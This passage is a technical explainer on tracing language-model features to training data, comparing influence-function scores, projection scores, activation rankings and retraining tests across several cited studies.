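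G is as big as H, so it needs a further approximation. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) uses one called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) on models with up to 52 billion parameters. EK-FAC treats each layer separately, ignoring interactions between layers. Within a layer, the gradient of a weight matrix for one token is the product of two vectors, the layer's input a and the gradient s at its output. EK-FAC assumes that a and s vary independently, so the layer's curvature depends on two much smaller matrices, the average of aaᵀ and the average of ssᵀ. For the weight matrix above, these together have about 34 million entries.

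The eigenvectors of the two small matrices provide a new set of axes for the layer's parameters. EK-FAC measures the curvature along each axis as the average squared gradient along that axis, whereas an older method, K-FAC, calculates it by multiplying the matrices' eigenvalues. To apply (G + λI)⁻¹ to a gradient, the program rotates the gradient onto the new axes, divides each coordinate by the measured curvature plus λ, and rotates the result back.

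The gradients used to estimate G should come from tokens sampled from the model's own predictions. An easy mistake is to use the tokens that actually came next in the training text, which gives a different matrix with less favourable properties.

Grosse and colleagues found EK-FAC about as accurate as an older iterative method and far faster. EK-FAC treats layers separately, so the total score is the sum of one contribution from each layer. Dixon and colleagues use these contributions to find texts that are highly influential at one depth and negligible at another.

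### The full procedure

Applied to the LaTeX latent, the whole calculation goes like this:

1. Choose the latent and keep its dictionary fixed.
2. Choose probe inputs on which the latent is active, for example a few hundred formulas from outside the training set.
3. Define the measurement f, such as the latent's average activation over the tokens of those formulas.
4. Choose which of the model's parameters to include.
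5. Compute the gradient of f with respect to those parameters.
6. Estimate the curvature with EK-FAC on a sample of the training data, and multiply the feature gradient by (G + λI)⁻¹.
7. For each training text, compute the gradient of its loss, multiply it coordinate by coordinate with the corrected feature gradient, add up the results and reverse the sign.
8. Sort the training texts by score.

Giving more weight in training to the texts at the top should strengthen the latent's response to the probe formulas, and giving more weight to those at the bottom should weaken it. Many texts in between usually have scores near zero.

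Correcting the feature gradient takes much less computation than correcting the training gradients, because there is only one feature gradient and there may be millions of texts. Most of the remaining computation goes into calculating a gradient for every text. Grosse and colleagues reduced it by scoring dozens of queries at once and, in some experiments, by first selecting texts that shared distinctive words with the query. They could search only a fraction of the pretraining data and say they probably missed texts more influential than those they found. Selecting texts by shared words could miss even more of them for an abstract feature, because its most influential texts may share few words with the probes.

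Chen and colleagues calculate the effect only on the parameters of the component they are studying, which takes less compute. Scoring took 11.6 GPU-hours for a model with 14 million parameters and 384 for one with 7 billion. They also track the component through training to find the period in which it forms, then score only the texts from that period.

Choosing the probes and the measurement takes some care. For induction heads, Chen and colleagues used random tokens repeated in blocks, so that the scores would reflect the copying mechanism rather than any subject matter. Dixon and colleagues measure the probability of an output instead of an activation, and they compare two endings for each prompt. For example, "She looked out the window and saw an elegant tall" might continue with "giraffe" or "cloud". Subtracting one ending's probability from the other's and averaging over many such pairs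 removes much of the effect of the particular prompt. The same method would work for the LaTeX latent if each formula were paired with the same mathematics in words.

A more direct method is to take a training step on an example and measure how the feature changes. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) did this in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* to study how 200 fine-tuning examples affect refusals in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. For each example, they took one small step, recorded how the model's internal state changed on a set of evaluation prompts, and used this to calculate the change in 75 SAE latents. For a small plain gradient step of size η, a measurement f changes by about −η∇fᵀ∇L, which is the influence formula without the curvature correction. The calculation assumes that latents inactive on a prompt stay inactive, so it misses any training example that would switch one on. The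 gradient of f has the same limitation, so the probe inputs must already activate the latent.

### Why the two rankings should overlap

For a neuron inside the model, there is a good reason to expect strongly activating texts among the influential ones. Suppose that the neuron uses a ReLU, a function that passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Its activation on a token is

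max(0, w·x)

where x is the internal state that enters the layer and w is the list of the neuron's incoming weights. On a token where w·x is negative, a small change to w leaves the activation at zero. The gradient with respect to w is therefore zero too, and the token does nothing to train those weights. A text on which the neuron is never active has no direct influence on what activates it.

On a token where the neuron is active, the gradient of the loss with respect to w is δx, where δ is the rate at which the loss would rise if the neuron's activation rose. The gradient of the activation on a probe token is the probe's internal state, xₚ. Leaving out the curvature correction, the influence of a text on that probe is

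−(δ₁ x₁·xₚ + δ₂ x₂·xₚ + …)

summed over the tokens on which the neuron is active. To score highly, a text must activate the neuron and must also produce internal states similar to those of the probes. Top-activating texts will often do both, especially if the researcher took the probes from the top of the activation list.

This sum doesn't include the strength of the activation, so a token that barely activates the neuron can contribute as much as the one that activates it most. But tokens that activate it strongly tend to have states with a large component along w, as the probes do, and this makes x·xₚ larger.

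A text on which this neuron is inactive has exactly zero influence only under certain conditions. If the curvature correction covers a whole layer, correlations between neurons can give such a text some influence. Many language models also use activation functions smoother than ReLU, which leave a small gradient on inactive tokens. Others multiply two terms to get the activation, so a neuron's activation can be near zero while its gradient is sizeable.

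The argument fails altogether for an SAE latent. The latent may have its own ReLU, but that ReLU is part of the dictionary, and the language model's training loss doesn't pass through it. Texts on which the latent is inactive can therefore still change the model's parameters in ways that strengthen it. The texts that activate the latent and the texts that influence it probably still overlap somewhat, because texts with similar internal states often have similar gradients.

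### Why the two rankings can differ

The three-point example shows that a training example's effect depends heavily on the error. In a language model, the corresponding quantity is δ, which has a size and a sign. It is close to zero if the model predicts the text well or if the neuron makes no difference to the prediction, and positive if the neuron's activation makes the prediction worse. For example, a LaTeX neuron might be strongly active on program code full of backslashes and raise the probability of a formula where none follows. Training on that code would weaken the neuron's response to code and perhaps to formulas as well. The code would appear near the top of the activation list and near the bottom of the influence list. It would still be important in shaping the neuron, since texts like this teach the model to tell code from mathematics.

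A training text can also affect a neuron by changing earlier layers. These layers produce the state x that reaches the neuron, and every training text adjusts them to some degree. For example, training on ordinary prose might make an early layer track whether a bracket is still open, which a later neuron then uses for formulas. The prose would never activate that neuron, but without it the neuron would receive a less useful input. A latent is a direction in the state that earlier layers build up, so everything the model contributes to it comes from those layers.

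The rankings can also differ because each set of gradients describes only one point in training. If training on A, B and C starts from w = 0, the first gradients are −9 for A, −2 for B and 0 for C, so A supplies 9/11 of the first step towards w = 1. At the end of training, A's gradient is zero, and removing A would still leave w at 1 because B and C average out to the same answer. Whether A "caused" the neuron's final weight therefore depends on whether "caused" means that A moved the weight during training or that the final weight would be different without A. An influence score computed at the end of training captures neither A's early contribution nor its role in holding w in place.

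### From influence to a projection score

Influence scores are slow to compute, so many researchers want faster substitutes. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) starts with an influence score for a direction in the model's internal state and simplifies it to a projection score. This derivation is the clearest account so far of how activation rankings and influence rankings are related.

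Let v be the feature's direction and a(x) the model's state at some layer on input x, so that the measurement is f = v·a(x). Let J be the matrix of derivatives of that state with respect to the parameters, written Jₚ for a probe and J_z for a training example. Finally, let g be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the state at that layer. By the chain rule, ∇f = Jₚᵀv and, for parameters at or below the layer, ∇L = J_zᵀg. Parameters above the layer can't affect f. The derivation then runs as follows, with y for the answer in the training example and y′ for the answer the model itself would give:

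| Step | Resulting score | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the chain rule | −vᵀJₚH⁻¹J_zᵀg | Exact rewriting of the influence score |
| Set H to the identity | −vᵀMg, where M = JₚJ_zᵀ | Approximation |
| Set M to the identity | −vᵀg | Heuristic |
| Replace −g with an activation difference | vᵀ[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)] | Heuristic |
| Drop the model's own answer | vᵀa(x, y) | Heuristic |

Setting H to the identity ignores how the other training data limits each example's effect. This common shortcut gives the same ranking as very heavy damping. Kowal and colleagues note that it has had mixed results.

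M describes how much a change caused by the training example carries over to the probe. In the simplest case, where a single weight matrix produces the state from an input, M is the identity multiplied by the similarity of the training and probe inputs. Setting M to the identity therefore treats every training text as equally relevant to every probe. It also removes the probe inputs from the formula, so the score no longer depends on where the researcher wanted to measure the feature. The paper does this to avoid computing J and gives no bound on the resulting error.

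Replacing the gradient g with an activation difference is plausible because, when the training answer differs from the model's own, training should move the model from the state for its own answer towards the state for the training answer. The difference and g may well point in similar directions, but the chain rule doesn't imply this, because g concerns small changes to the state on one fixed text, while the difference compares the states on two different texts.

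Kowal and colleagues start with the minus sign of the standard formula, but drop it when they define their score for directions and then set v·g proportional to the activation difference. Since g points towards higher loss, training moves the state along −g, so a positive v·g would mean that training on the example weakens the feature. The table keeps the minus sign, so −v·g matches the activation difference. Throughout, a positive score means that the example should strengthen the feature.

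The last step removes the comparison with what the model already does. The three-point example roughly illustrates the effect. The target minus the current activation is 0 for A, 1 for B and −1 for C, which ranks them correctly by influence. Dropping the current activation leaves the targets 3, 2 and 0, so A ranks first even though the neuron's activation already matches its target. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that a plain projection score can be high for texts that resemble the model's existing answers, and that fine-tuning on those texts would change little.

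This leaves v·a(x, y), the activation of the feature's direction on the training example. Sorting by it gives the top-activating examples in the training set. Only the first part of this path from influence to activation is a derivation. Kowal and colleagues call the projection methods first-order approximations of their influence score, which is too generous for the later steps. The case for using these methods therefore rests on experiments and speed. In experiments, they often competed well with influence scores at selecting harmful fine-tuning data. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds by plain projection and 1,170 seconds by influence, not counting the time to estimate the curvature.

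### What the procedure assumes

The derivation of the influence score assumes that training has reached a minimum and that retraining would lead to a nearby one. Neither is generally true of a neural network. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) compared influence estimates with actual retraining and split the mismatch into five parts. Three of them accounted for most of it. The first is that retraining starts from random parameters, whereas influence functions describe a change from the trained ones. The second is that damping holds the parameters close to their current values. The third is that training had not finished, so part of the effect of retraining is just the effect of training for longer. The other two parts, the errors from the linear approximation and from approximating the matrix inverse, were at least ten times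 smaller for most networks.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are fairly accurate estimates of a different quantity, the change one would get by starting from the trained model and changing the weight on one example, with a penalty for altering the parameters or the predictions on the training data. This is reassuring for finding mislabelled images, but less so for tracing where a feature came from. If a model already has a LaTeX feature, changing the weight on any particular formula may have little effect, even if the model learned a lot from formulas earlier in training. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss important nonlinear events in training, including the formation of complex circuits. The scores can still be useful for studying formation, as the retraining experiments of Chen and colleagues on attention heads show, but their usefulness has to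 be tested for each kind of feature.

The formula also assumes a small change in weight, which is reasonable for one document among millions but doubtful for all the LaTeX in the training data. Koh and colleagues tested this with simple classifiers on five datasets. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups of related examples, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data, and retrained without each group. The estimated effects were often far too small, but they ranked the groups well, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. Koh and colleagues also construct cases in which the ranking fails. In the three-point example, removing B alone and removing both A and B have the same estimated effect, but their real effects differ by a factor of ten.

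*On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) adds a second-order term to the estimate, which brought it closer to the actual effects of removing groups of training examples in linear models. For neural networks, *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) compares group estimates with the full nonlinear version of the quantity that Bae and colleagues describe, rather than with the results of retraining. Good agreement would show that the estimates are calculated correctly, but not whether the feature would have formed without the group.

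Most calculations use gradients from a single checkpoint, a saved stage of training. Gradients from the final checkpoint describe how giving a text more weight would change the finished feature. Studying how the feature formed requires checkpoints from around the time it appeared, and the probe inputs must already activate it at those checkpoints. This may be impossible for the earliest stages, because a feature that doesn't exist yet has no activation to differentiate.

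The scores also depend on the probe inputs. If the probes for the LaTeX latent all come from algebra papers, the most influential texts may be ones that improve the model's handling of academic English, which the probes share with much of the training data. Repeating the calculation with formulas from forum posts would show how much of the ranking stays the same. The scores depend on what is measured, too. Chen and colleagues found that measuring only where an induction head attends, and not what it contributes to the output, picked out less effective training data.

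Finally, one has to choose which parameters to include. Chen and colleagues include only the component's own, which leaves out effects that pass through earlier layers. They considered adding up the influence along the whole path, but an induction head relies on an earlier head that attends to the previous token, so the total would mix the data that trained each head. For SAE latents they propose the encoder and decoder weights, but the language model's ordinary loss doesn't depend on these. Such a score could show how texts shape the latent within the SAE. To find out which texts led the model to represent formulas, one has to keep the SAE fixed and differentiate with respect to the model's own weights, up to the layer whose activations the SAE takes as input.

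## Comparing activation rankings with influence rankings

From the algebra, we can expect a feature's most activating texts to partly overlap with its most influential texts, but we can't tell how much. Measuring the overlap requires computing both rankings for the same feature over the same texts, which researchers have rarely done. Most of the evidence comes from studies that make related comparisons, such as influence scores against projection scores, and most of these studies measure a model's behaviour rather than a feature.

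### How much the two lists overlap

The most direct comparison is an exploratory study that one researcher did in about 20 hours. It used Gemma-2-2B and a published SAE for the model's layer 3 with about 16,000 latents. For each of 20 latents, the researcher ranked 10,000 documents from The Pile twice, once by the latent's highest activation in the document and once by an influence score for the latent, and compared the top 200 documents in each ranking.

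The measure of overlap was the Jaccard index, which is the number of documents on both lists divided by the number on at least one of them. If two lists of 200 share s documents, they contain 400 − s different documents between them, so

J = s / (400 − s)

The average was 0.468, or about 128 shared documents out of 200, and the study gives a spread of ±0.190. If that spread is one standard deviation, a latent that far below the average shared about 87 documents and one that far above it shared about 159. For some latents, the influential documents were rarely among the most activating ones.

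The chance level should be about 0.01, not the study's figure of about 0.02, which is the fraction of the 10,000 documents that fit on one list. Two random lists of 200 would share 200 × 200 / 10,000 = 4 documents on average, which gives a Jaccard index of 4/396. The correction makes the result look slightly better, but any method that picks out documents on the right subject will beat random lists. One latent responded to the word "short", and its most influential documents included Wikipedia articles about short films and short stories. A search for the word would have found those too, so the overlap with a keyword search would have been a more useful comparison.

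Activation and influence rankings shouldn't be expected to agree perfectly, since even two influence rankings can differ a lot. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) compares influence rankings for image classifiers using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of training examples that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Rankings based on the loss on a test image and rankings based on the classifier's raw output score had a τ of 0.408 on one image collection and 0.501 on another. If there were no ties, they agreed on about 70% and 75% of pairs, where chance is 50%. On the second collection, ranking examples by the effect of removing them had almost no relation to ranking them by the effect of giving them extra weight (τ between −0.052 and 0.060). Some of the mismatch between activation and influence rankings could therefore come from how influence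 is measured.

### Overlap that the method builds in

The 0.468 is probably too high, because the researcher used each latent's top-activating documents as the probe inputs. Influential texts tend to resemble the probes, so this choice tends to raise the influence rankings of other texts that strongly activate the latent. The problem is worse if the probes are also among the documents being ranked, because the calculation then compares each probe with itself. The researcher called this circularity one of the method's biggest limitations.

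Choosing probes without looking at the top of the activation list, and keeping them out of the collection being ranked, avoids this problem. For the LaTeX latent, one could write new formulas or take formulas from the middle of the activation range. If algebra papers still topped both lists, the overlap would be more informative.

The training loss may have added to the overlap. The researcher's logbook describes using the sum of the squared latent activations as a substitute for the SAE's real loss. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, the report on these SAEs, give the real loss as

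‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

where x is the model's internal state, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it and λ sets the size of the penalty. Let f be the latent's activation and d its direction. On a token where the latent is active, the gradient with respect to the weights that determine f is

| Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|
| Sum of squared activations | 2f x |
| Real loss | −2 [d·(x − x̂)] x |

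The penalty doesn't appear in the second row because a tiny change in the weights doesn't change how many latents are active.

With the substitute loss, each token counts in proportion to how strongly it activates the latent. A document's influence score therefore contains its activation as a factor, and the two rankings will resemble each other almost regardless of what the SAE has learned. With the real loss, each token counts in proportion to the error that remains along the latent's direction, so a token that the SAE already reconstructs perfectly contributes nothing, however active the latent is. In the example with three training points, this remaining error made the two rankings differ, and the substitute leaves it out. The substitute also has the wrong sign, since training to reduce it would push activations down. If the 0.468 was calculated with the substitute, it is very weak evidence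 about real influence.

Some of the documents may also be missing from the SAE's training data. Lieberum and colleagues trained their main SAEs on text from the same distribution as the pretraining data of Gemma 1, an earlier model, and they note that The Pile is a different dataset, though some documents may occur in both. For a document outside the SAE's training data, an influence score can only estimate the effect of adding it. The SAE also trained on 4 billion tokens, so even 10,000 documents from its training data would have been a tiny sample. The researcher expects a much lower overlap in a larger collection.

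The gradients went through the SAE's encoder but not through Gemma, so the scores relate to how the SAE came to have a latent for "short", not how Gemma learned to represent the word.

The researcher's next experiment needed no probe inputs because it measured the cosine similarity between the directions of two latents, which doesn't depend on any text. It used the SAE's reconstruction error as the loss. For 25 pairs of similar latents and 25 random pairs, the researcher scored 1,000 documents by whether training on them would push the two directions together or apart. The hypothesis was that both latents would be active on the same tokens in documents that pushed them together, and on different tokens in documents that pushed them apart. This was true of the top documents for one pair, a latent for statistics and one for mathematical expressions, which were both active on the same double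 hyphens. Across all the pairs, the researcher found no evidence for the hypothesis. The experiment avoids the circularity, but it didn't repeat the comparison of top-200 lists, so nobody knows how much of the 0.468 would remain without the circularity.

### Relevant texts can push in opposite directions

An influence ranking has two interesting ends, because training on a text can strengthen a feature or weaken it, while an activation ranking has only one. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked at where the texts from both ends fall on a feature's direction. They studied how four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters learn to abstain, or decline to answer questions that have no reliable answer. Using EK-FAC, they ranked the fine-tuning examples by their influence on the average log-probability of abstaining answers to 300 questions outside the training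 data. Separately, they found a direction in the model's internal state that distinguishes unanswerable questions from answerable ones, and calculated each example's projection score.

Examples from both ends of the influence ranking had much higher projection scores than the training data as a whole, but not the highest scores. One example predicted to strengthen abstention asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the answer declines because Alice is fictional. One predicted to weaken it asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the answer confidently compares them. Both questions invite an abstention, but only the first answer abstains. A high projection score therefore shows that examples are related to the feature, but not whether they strengthen or weaken it. Points B and C in the earlier example likewise had equal activations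 and opposite influence.

Kowal and colleagues ranked the examples in four fine-tuning datasets by four methods and compared the full rankings. The methods were plain projection, projection minus the projection of the model's own answer, influence on a direction, and ordinary influence on the model's output. The first three methods, which all use a direction, mostly agreed better with one another than the two projection methods agreed with ordinary influence. The two influence methods correlated only moderately, at 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the datasets, even though both use gradients and the same curvature correction.

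Kowal and colleagues conclude that projection and gradient methods measure fundamentally different kinds of influence. That may be right, but influence on a direction is both kinds of method, and its correlations with the other rankings suggest that the choice of target matters at least as much as the use of gradients. A projection ranking may therefore be a better substitute for a latent's influence ranking than an influence ranking for the model's answers.

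### Selecting data with each ranking

Researchers can also test a ranking by using it to select fine-tuning data and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. Kowal and colleagues used a direction associated with an "evil" persona to rank the examples in four datasets, which contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, or mistaken solutions to maths problems from GSM8K. Half of each dataset was harmless. Fine-tuning on such data can cause emergent misalignment, in which a narrow set of bad examples leads to broad misbehaviour. The researchers then fine-tuned the model again, either without the highest-ranked examples or on those examples alone, and had a language model rate how evil its answers were from 0 to 100.

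Influence on the direction worked best on all four datasets. In some cases, training on only the top-ranked 10% to 20% of examples made the model considerably more evil than training on the whole mixture. Projection beat ordinary influence on the opinions and the medical advice, where the bad examples resemble the behaviour the judge was rating. On the maths mistakes, projection sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples.

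The method presumably failed because a wrong answer to a word problem doesn't look evil and so activates the evil direction only weakly. Training on many such answers can still make the model worse, but a ranking by activation can't detect this. Subtracting the projection of the model's own answer could make the method work on this dataset. That version took 142 seconds per 1,000 examples, which was still about eight times as fast as computing influence on the direction.

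Plain projection did best on a more realistic task. OASST1 is a collection of conversations written by volunteers, about 2% to 3% of them toxic. Kowal and colleagues used each method to select the safest examples and fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on them. Training on the whole collection raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that plain projection ranked safest also gave an instruction score of 67, with an evil score of 0.8. One would expect toxic conversations to activate an evil direction, so a fast search for strong activations may be enough for this task. The differences in evil scores are also small, at less than 2 points out of 100.

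None of these experiments tested where a feature came from. The model could already represent the trait before fine-tuning, and the judge rated only the model's answers. Nobody checked whether removing the examples changed the direction or its activations. A method that cleans a dataset very well could therefore still be a poor guide to how the feature formed.

Luo and colleagues tested influence rankings more strictly by comparing the selected examples with random ones. They took 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples from either end of the ranking, deleted them or doubled their weight, and retrained. On all four models, the effects on abstention were unstable, often no better than those of random examples, and sometimes in the wrong direction. Trying other weights didn't help. They also kept each question and rewrote its answer to encourage or discourage the behaviour.

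They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests in the model OLMo2-7B. Its score on HarmBench, a standard set of such requests, was 0.841 after normal fine-tuning, where higher is safer. The changes gave these scores:

| Examples changed | Double weight | Deleted | Rewritten to refuse | Rewritten to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted to strengthen refusal | 0.816 | 0.825 | 0.859 | 0.416 |
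| Predicted to weaken refusal | 0.863 | 0.825 | 0.838 | 0.584 |
| Random | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of the examples that should have strengthened refusal lowered the score, and doubling the weight of those that should have weakened it raised the score. Deleting either group had the same effect. These differences are small enough to be noise, which is a problem for a method meant to predict the effect of changing an example's weight. Rewriting the examples to comply had a far larger effect, and that effect was larger for examples chosen by the influence ranking than for random ones.

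Luo and colleagues rewrote training examples as abstentions, which increased abstention more when the examples came from either end of the influence ranking than when they were chosen at random. OLMo2-7B abstained on 47% of unanswerable questions after normal fine-tuning, 50% with random examples rewritten, and 60% and 63% with examples from the two ends of the ranking rewritten.

Luo and colleagues then rewrote the examples with the highest projection scores instead. These worked about as well as the influential examples when the new answers discouraged abstention, but much less well when the new answers encouraged it. They suggest that many of these examples already contained an abstaining answer, so rewriting them taught the model little. The influence ranking was better at finding examples where a different answer would matter.

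This is an advantage over projection for rewriting, but the ranking was unreliable for changes in weight, which influence scores are meant to predict. To tell whether the LaTeX latent depends on certain papers, we need to know the effect of removing them. Removal may have failed here partly because other examples taught the same behaviour, as with the hundred copies.

### Texts that contain only part of a pattern

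A feature for a grammatical pattern should be active where the pattern occurs. But the most influential sentences for the pattern need not contain it, as Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) found in *Under the Influence* with small language models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They trained each model once on all the data and once without the sentences that contained a chosen pattern. They then looked only at test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, where the removed sentences as a group had made a difference.

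One of the patterns was the use of words like "anymore", which normally need a negation. Removing the sentences with this pattern lowered the largest model's accuracy from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers then took a correct and an incorrect test sentence, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", and ranked a sample of millions of training sentences by their influence on the correct one minus their influence on the incorrect one.

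The share of the ten most influential sentences that contained the pattern varied a lot. It was up to 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", at most 51% for words like "anymore" and for the word order in questions such as "Which girls ran?", and about 30% for "himself" and "herself". Many of the remaining influential sentences contained part of the pattern. A sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but a model could still learn from it that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns.

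The share was even lower for facts. Each fact linked two names, such as Paris and France. In the model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the ten most influential sentences contained both names, and another 66% contained just one. Some of these were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23.", whose high ranking Sindlinger and colleagues attribute to a step that scales all gradients to the same length, which gives very short texts too much weight.

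The comparison with activation rankings is indirect because no feature's activation was measured. But a feature specific to the fact that Paris is the capital of France would probably not be very active on a sentence about a restaurant in Paris. If such sentences help the model learn the fact, a list of top-activating examples would miss most of the training examples that mattered.

The retraining doesn't settle whether sentences with only one of the two names help. For facts, the researchers removed these sentences if the name occurred fewer than 30,000 times, but they also removed sentences with both names, so the two effects can't be separated. The overall effect was also small. Accuracy on facts that Wikipedia covered adequately fell by only 3.2 points, from 20.5%. A clearer test would remove only the sentences with one name.

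Sindlinger and colleagues included a keyword search, which the study of SAE latents lacked. The search used BM25, a standard formula for ranking texts by shared words. For "himself" and "herself", all of its top ten sentences contained the pattern, compared with about 30% for the best influence method. It tied with the best influence method on questions and did worse on everything else. A sentence can contain "himself" without having taught the model anything new, so finding more matches doesn't make keyword search better at finding causes, and a ranking full of obviously relevant texts isn't evidence of successful attribution.

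For "There are" sentences, questions and facts, ranking sentences by their influence on the correct test sentence alone worked about as well as using the incorrect sentence too. For reflexive pronouns and words like "anymore", the researchers needed both. Probes for a latent may need to be paired in a similar way, which is the idea behind the paired endings that Dixon and colleagues use.

### A latent's activation and its link to behaviour

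Researchers often care about a latent because of a behaviour that goes with it, such as refusing a request. Training can change the latent, the behaviour or both. Habibi and colleagues separate these effects in their study of 200 fine-tuning examples. They fitted a ridge regression that predicts the log-probability of the answer "I can't" from the activations of 75 latents. Each latent's coefficient describes how the prediction changes as that latent's activation rises and the others stay the same. A training step can alter the coefficient by changing the activations on the evaluation prompts (ΔX) or the probabilities of refusal (ΔY).

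The two changes can have opposite signs. Suppose there is one latent, with activations of 1 and 2 on two prompts whose refusal scores are 1 and 2, and no penalty on the coefficient. The coefficient is the sum of activation times score divided by the sum of squared activations, which is 5/5 = 1. If training raises only the scores, by 10%, the coefficient rises to 1.1. If it raises only the activations, by 10%, the coefficient falls to 5.5/6.05, or about 0.91. An example that strengthens a latent can therefore weaken its apparent link to the behaviour, and a ranking by one effect may differ greatly from a ranking by the other.

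Habibi and colleagues describe a latent that responds, among other things, to requests to characterise religious and ethnic groups. Before fine-tuning, the model refused only 32% of the 50 prompts that most activated the latent, compared with 43% of prompts overall. Training examples in which the model refuses a harmful request changed the latent's activation about as much as examples in which it answers a harmless one, but the refusals raised the probability of refusing considerably more. Measuring only the change in activation would miss this difference.

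Examples also affected latents that had little to do with their content. One example, a refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog, strengthened the link between refusal and a latent for violent scenes, as expected, but it also strengthened the link between refusal and the latent for religious and ethnic groups. The warthog example is unlikely to be among the texts that most activate that second latent.

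The regression is a crude summary of the model, so these coefficients need some caution. It predicted with 64% to 70% accuracy whether the model would refuse. On the mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, its accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome. An example could also affect refusal through latents outside the 75.

Habibi and colleagues then retrained the model without examples that human reviewers judged to have mainly affected the wrong latents. Accuracy on 200 prompts rose from 79.5% with all the examples to 84.0%. Before this fine-tuning, the model had scored 85.0% but refused far fewer of the harmful requests. Removing examples also changed the size of the training set and its balance of refusals and ordinary answers, and the researchers did not test removing random examples instead. The improvement may therefore have had little to do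 with which latents the examples affected.

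## Removing or repeating training examples and retraining

A retraining test changes the training data and trains the model again, whereas an influence score only estimates how a feature would change if the data were different. If two training runs differ only in whether they include certain texts, and the feature forms in just one of them, those texts caused the difference. This holds even if the texts had low influence scores or never activated the feature. The test also works where influence scores fail, such as when the data contains a hundred interchangeable copies of one example, because a researcher can remove all the copies at once.

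The result of retraining applies to one way of training. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), which traces the behaviour of tabular-data models back to their synthetic training tasks, treats the measured effect as specific to the removal and the training algorithm, not as a fixed property of the data. Removing the same LaTeX papers could have more or less effect in a larger model or a longer training run.

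### What the test has to control

Removing 10,000 texts from a corpus has effects that don't depend on what the texts contain. The model trains on less data, possibly in a different order. Researchers therefore need a comparison run that leaves out an equal number of randomly chosen texts. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) makes this comparison for image generators, testing whether removing a coherent group of images has a larger effect than removing the same number at random.

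Comparing against random removal controls for the number of texts removed but not for their obvious properties. Suppose the texts with the highest influence on the LaTeX latent are all long and full of backslashes. Removing them might weaken the latent only because the model is then trained on fewer backslashes. A second comparison could remove texts with the same length, source and number of backslashes but lower influence scores. If that weakened the latent just as much, a simple search for texts with these properties would have worked as well as the influence ranking.

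Chance is another problem, because two runs on identical data can produce different models if they start from different random parameters or use the data in a different order. *LoRIF* (2026) controls for this when removing single examples from the training of GPT-2 small. Within each random seed, the runs with and without an example start from the same parameters and use the same batches in the same order, except that the removed example's batch has seven examples instead of eight. The results are then averaged over several seeds. The 50 removed examples were chosen at random before any scoring, so the test covers ordinary examples as well as those that an influence method ranks highly. Even so, Yu and colleagues warn that randomness in training affects the results of removing single examples, and that a method can agree with those results without being better at finding the documents that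 taught a fact.

The effect of a removal also depends on when in training it happens. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports 48 removals in each of four training periods as a model acquired a skill. The typical effect on the model's loss was 44 times smaller in the last period than in the first. The data may stop mattering once the model has the skill, but learning rates also usually fall during training, so the same text moves the parameters less if it comes late. A removal that has no effect near the end of training is therefore poor evidence that similar texts had no effect earlier.

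### An early test with image classifiers

Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, applied a retraining test to concepts inside image classifiers. They trained ResNet-18 networks on a tenth of ImageNet, about 128,000 photographs. The two concepts they studied were snakes and transitions between fine detail and a smooth area, such as fur against a plain background. Earlier research had found neurons that detect such transitions in another classifier, InceptionV1, and named them high-low frequency detectors.

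Konz and colleagues defined the second concept using the images that most activated these InceptionV1 neurons. They kept the top 0.001% of ImageNet images and added an equal number of random images for contrast, which gave them 362 images for training and 20 for testing. They then looked for the images from which another network had learned the same concept.

To measure whether a ResNet-18 had learned the concept, they froze the network and trained a linear classifier to recognise the concept from the activations of one hidden layer. They then used TRAK to rank the network's training images by their influence on the classifier's predictions. Researchers often call such a classifier a probe, but it is unrelated to the probe inputs of an influence calculation.

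TRAK makes influence easier to calculate by treating the network as a linear model, in which the effect of each example has a simple formula. It computes a gradient for each training image, compresses it from millions of numbers to a much shorter list by random projection, and uses these lists as the linear model's inputs. It then averages the scores over several networks trained from different seeds, in this case 20, so that the ranking depends less on any one training run.

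The top-ranked images looked plausible. For the transition concept, they included pomegranate seeds on a flat background and the stitching of a baseball beside its smooth cover. Some of the lowest-ranked images also showed such transitions. Luo and colleagues similarly found texts about abstention at both ends of their ranking.

Konz and colleagues then removed the 100, 1,000 or 10,000 top-ranked images, retrained the networks, and trained new linear classifiers on the same concept images as before. The classifiers' accuracy didn't change for either concept, even though the largest removal took out about 8% of the training set. The researchers conclude that networks learn these concepts from a broad range of examples rather than a special few.

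The result for the transition concept is weaker than it sounds because it rests on 20 test images, each worth 5 percentage points of accuracy. If a linear classifier's true accuracy were 80%, its measured accuracy on 20 images would typically be off by about 9 points, so a moderate loss could easily go unnoticed. Konz and colleagues attribute the identical scores after different removals to the small test set. The test for the snake concept is more sensitive because it used 170 images. But the training set contained only 2,187 pictures of snakes, so removing 10,000 images could have removed all of them or very few, and the result would mean something different in each case.

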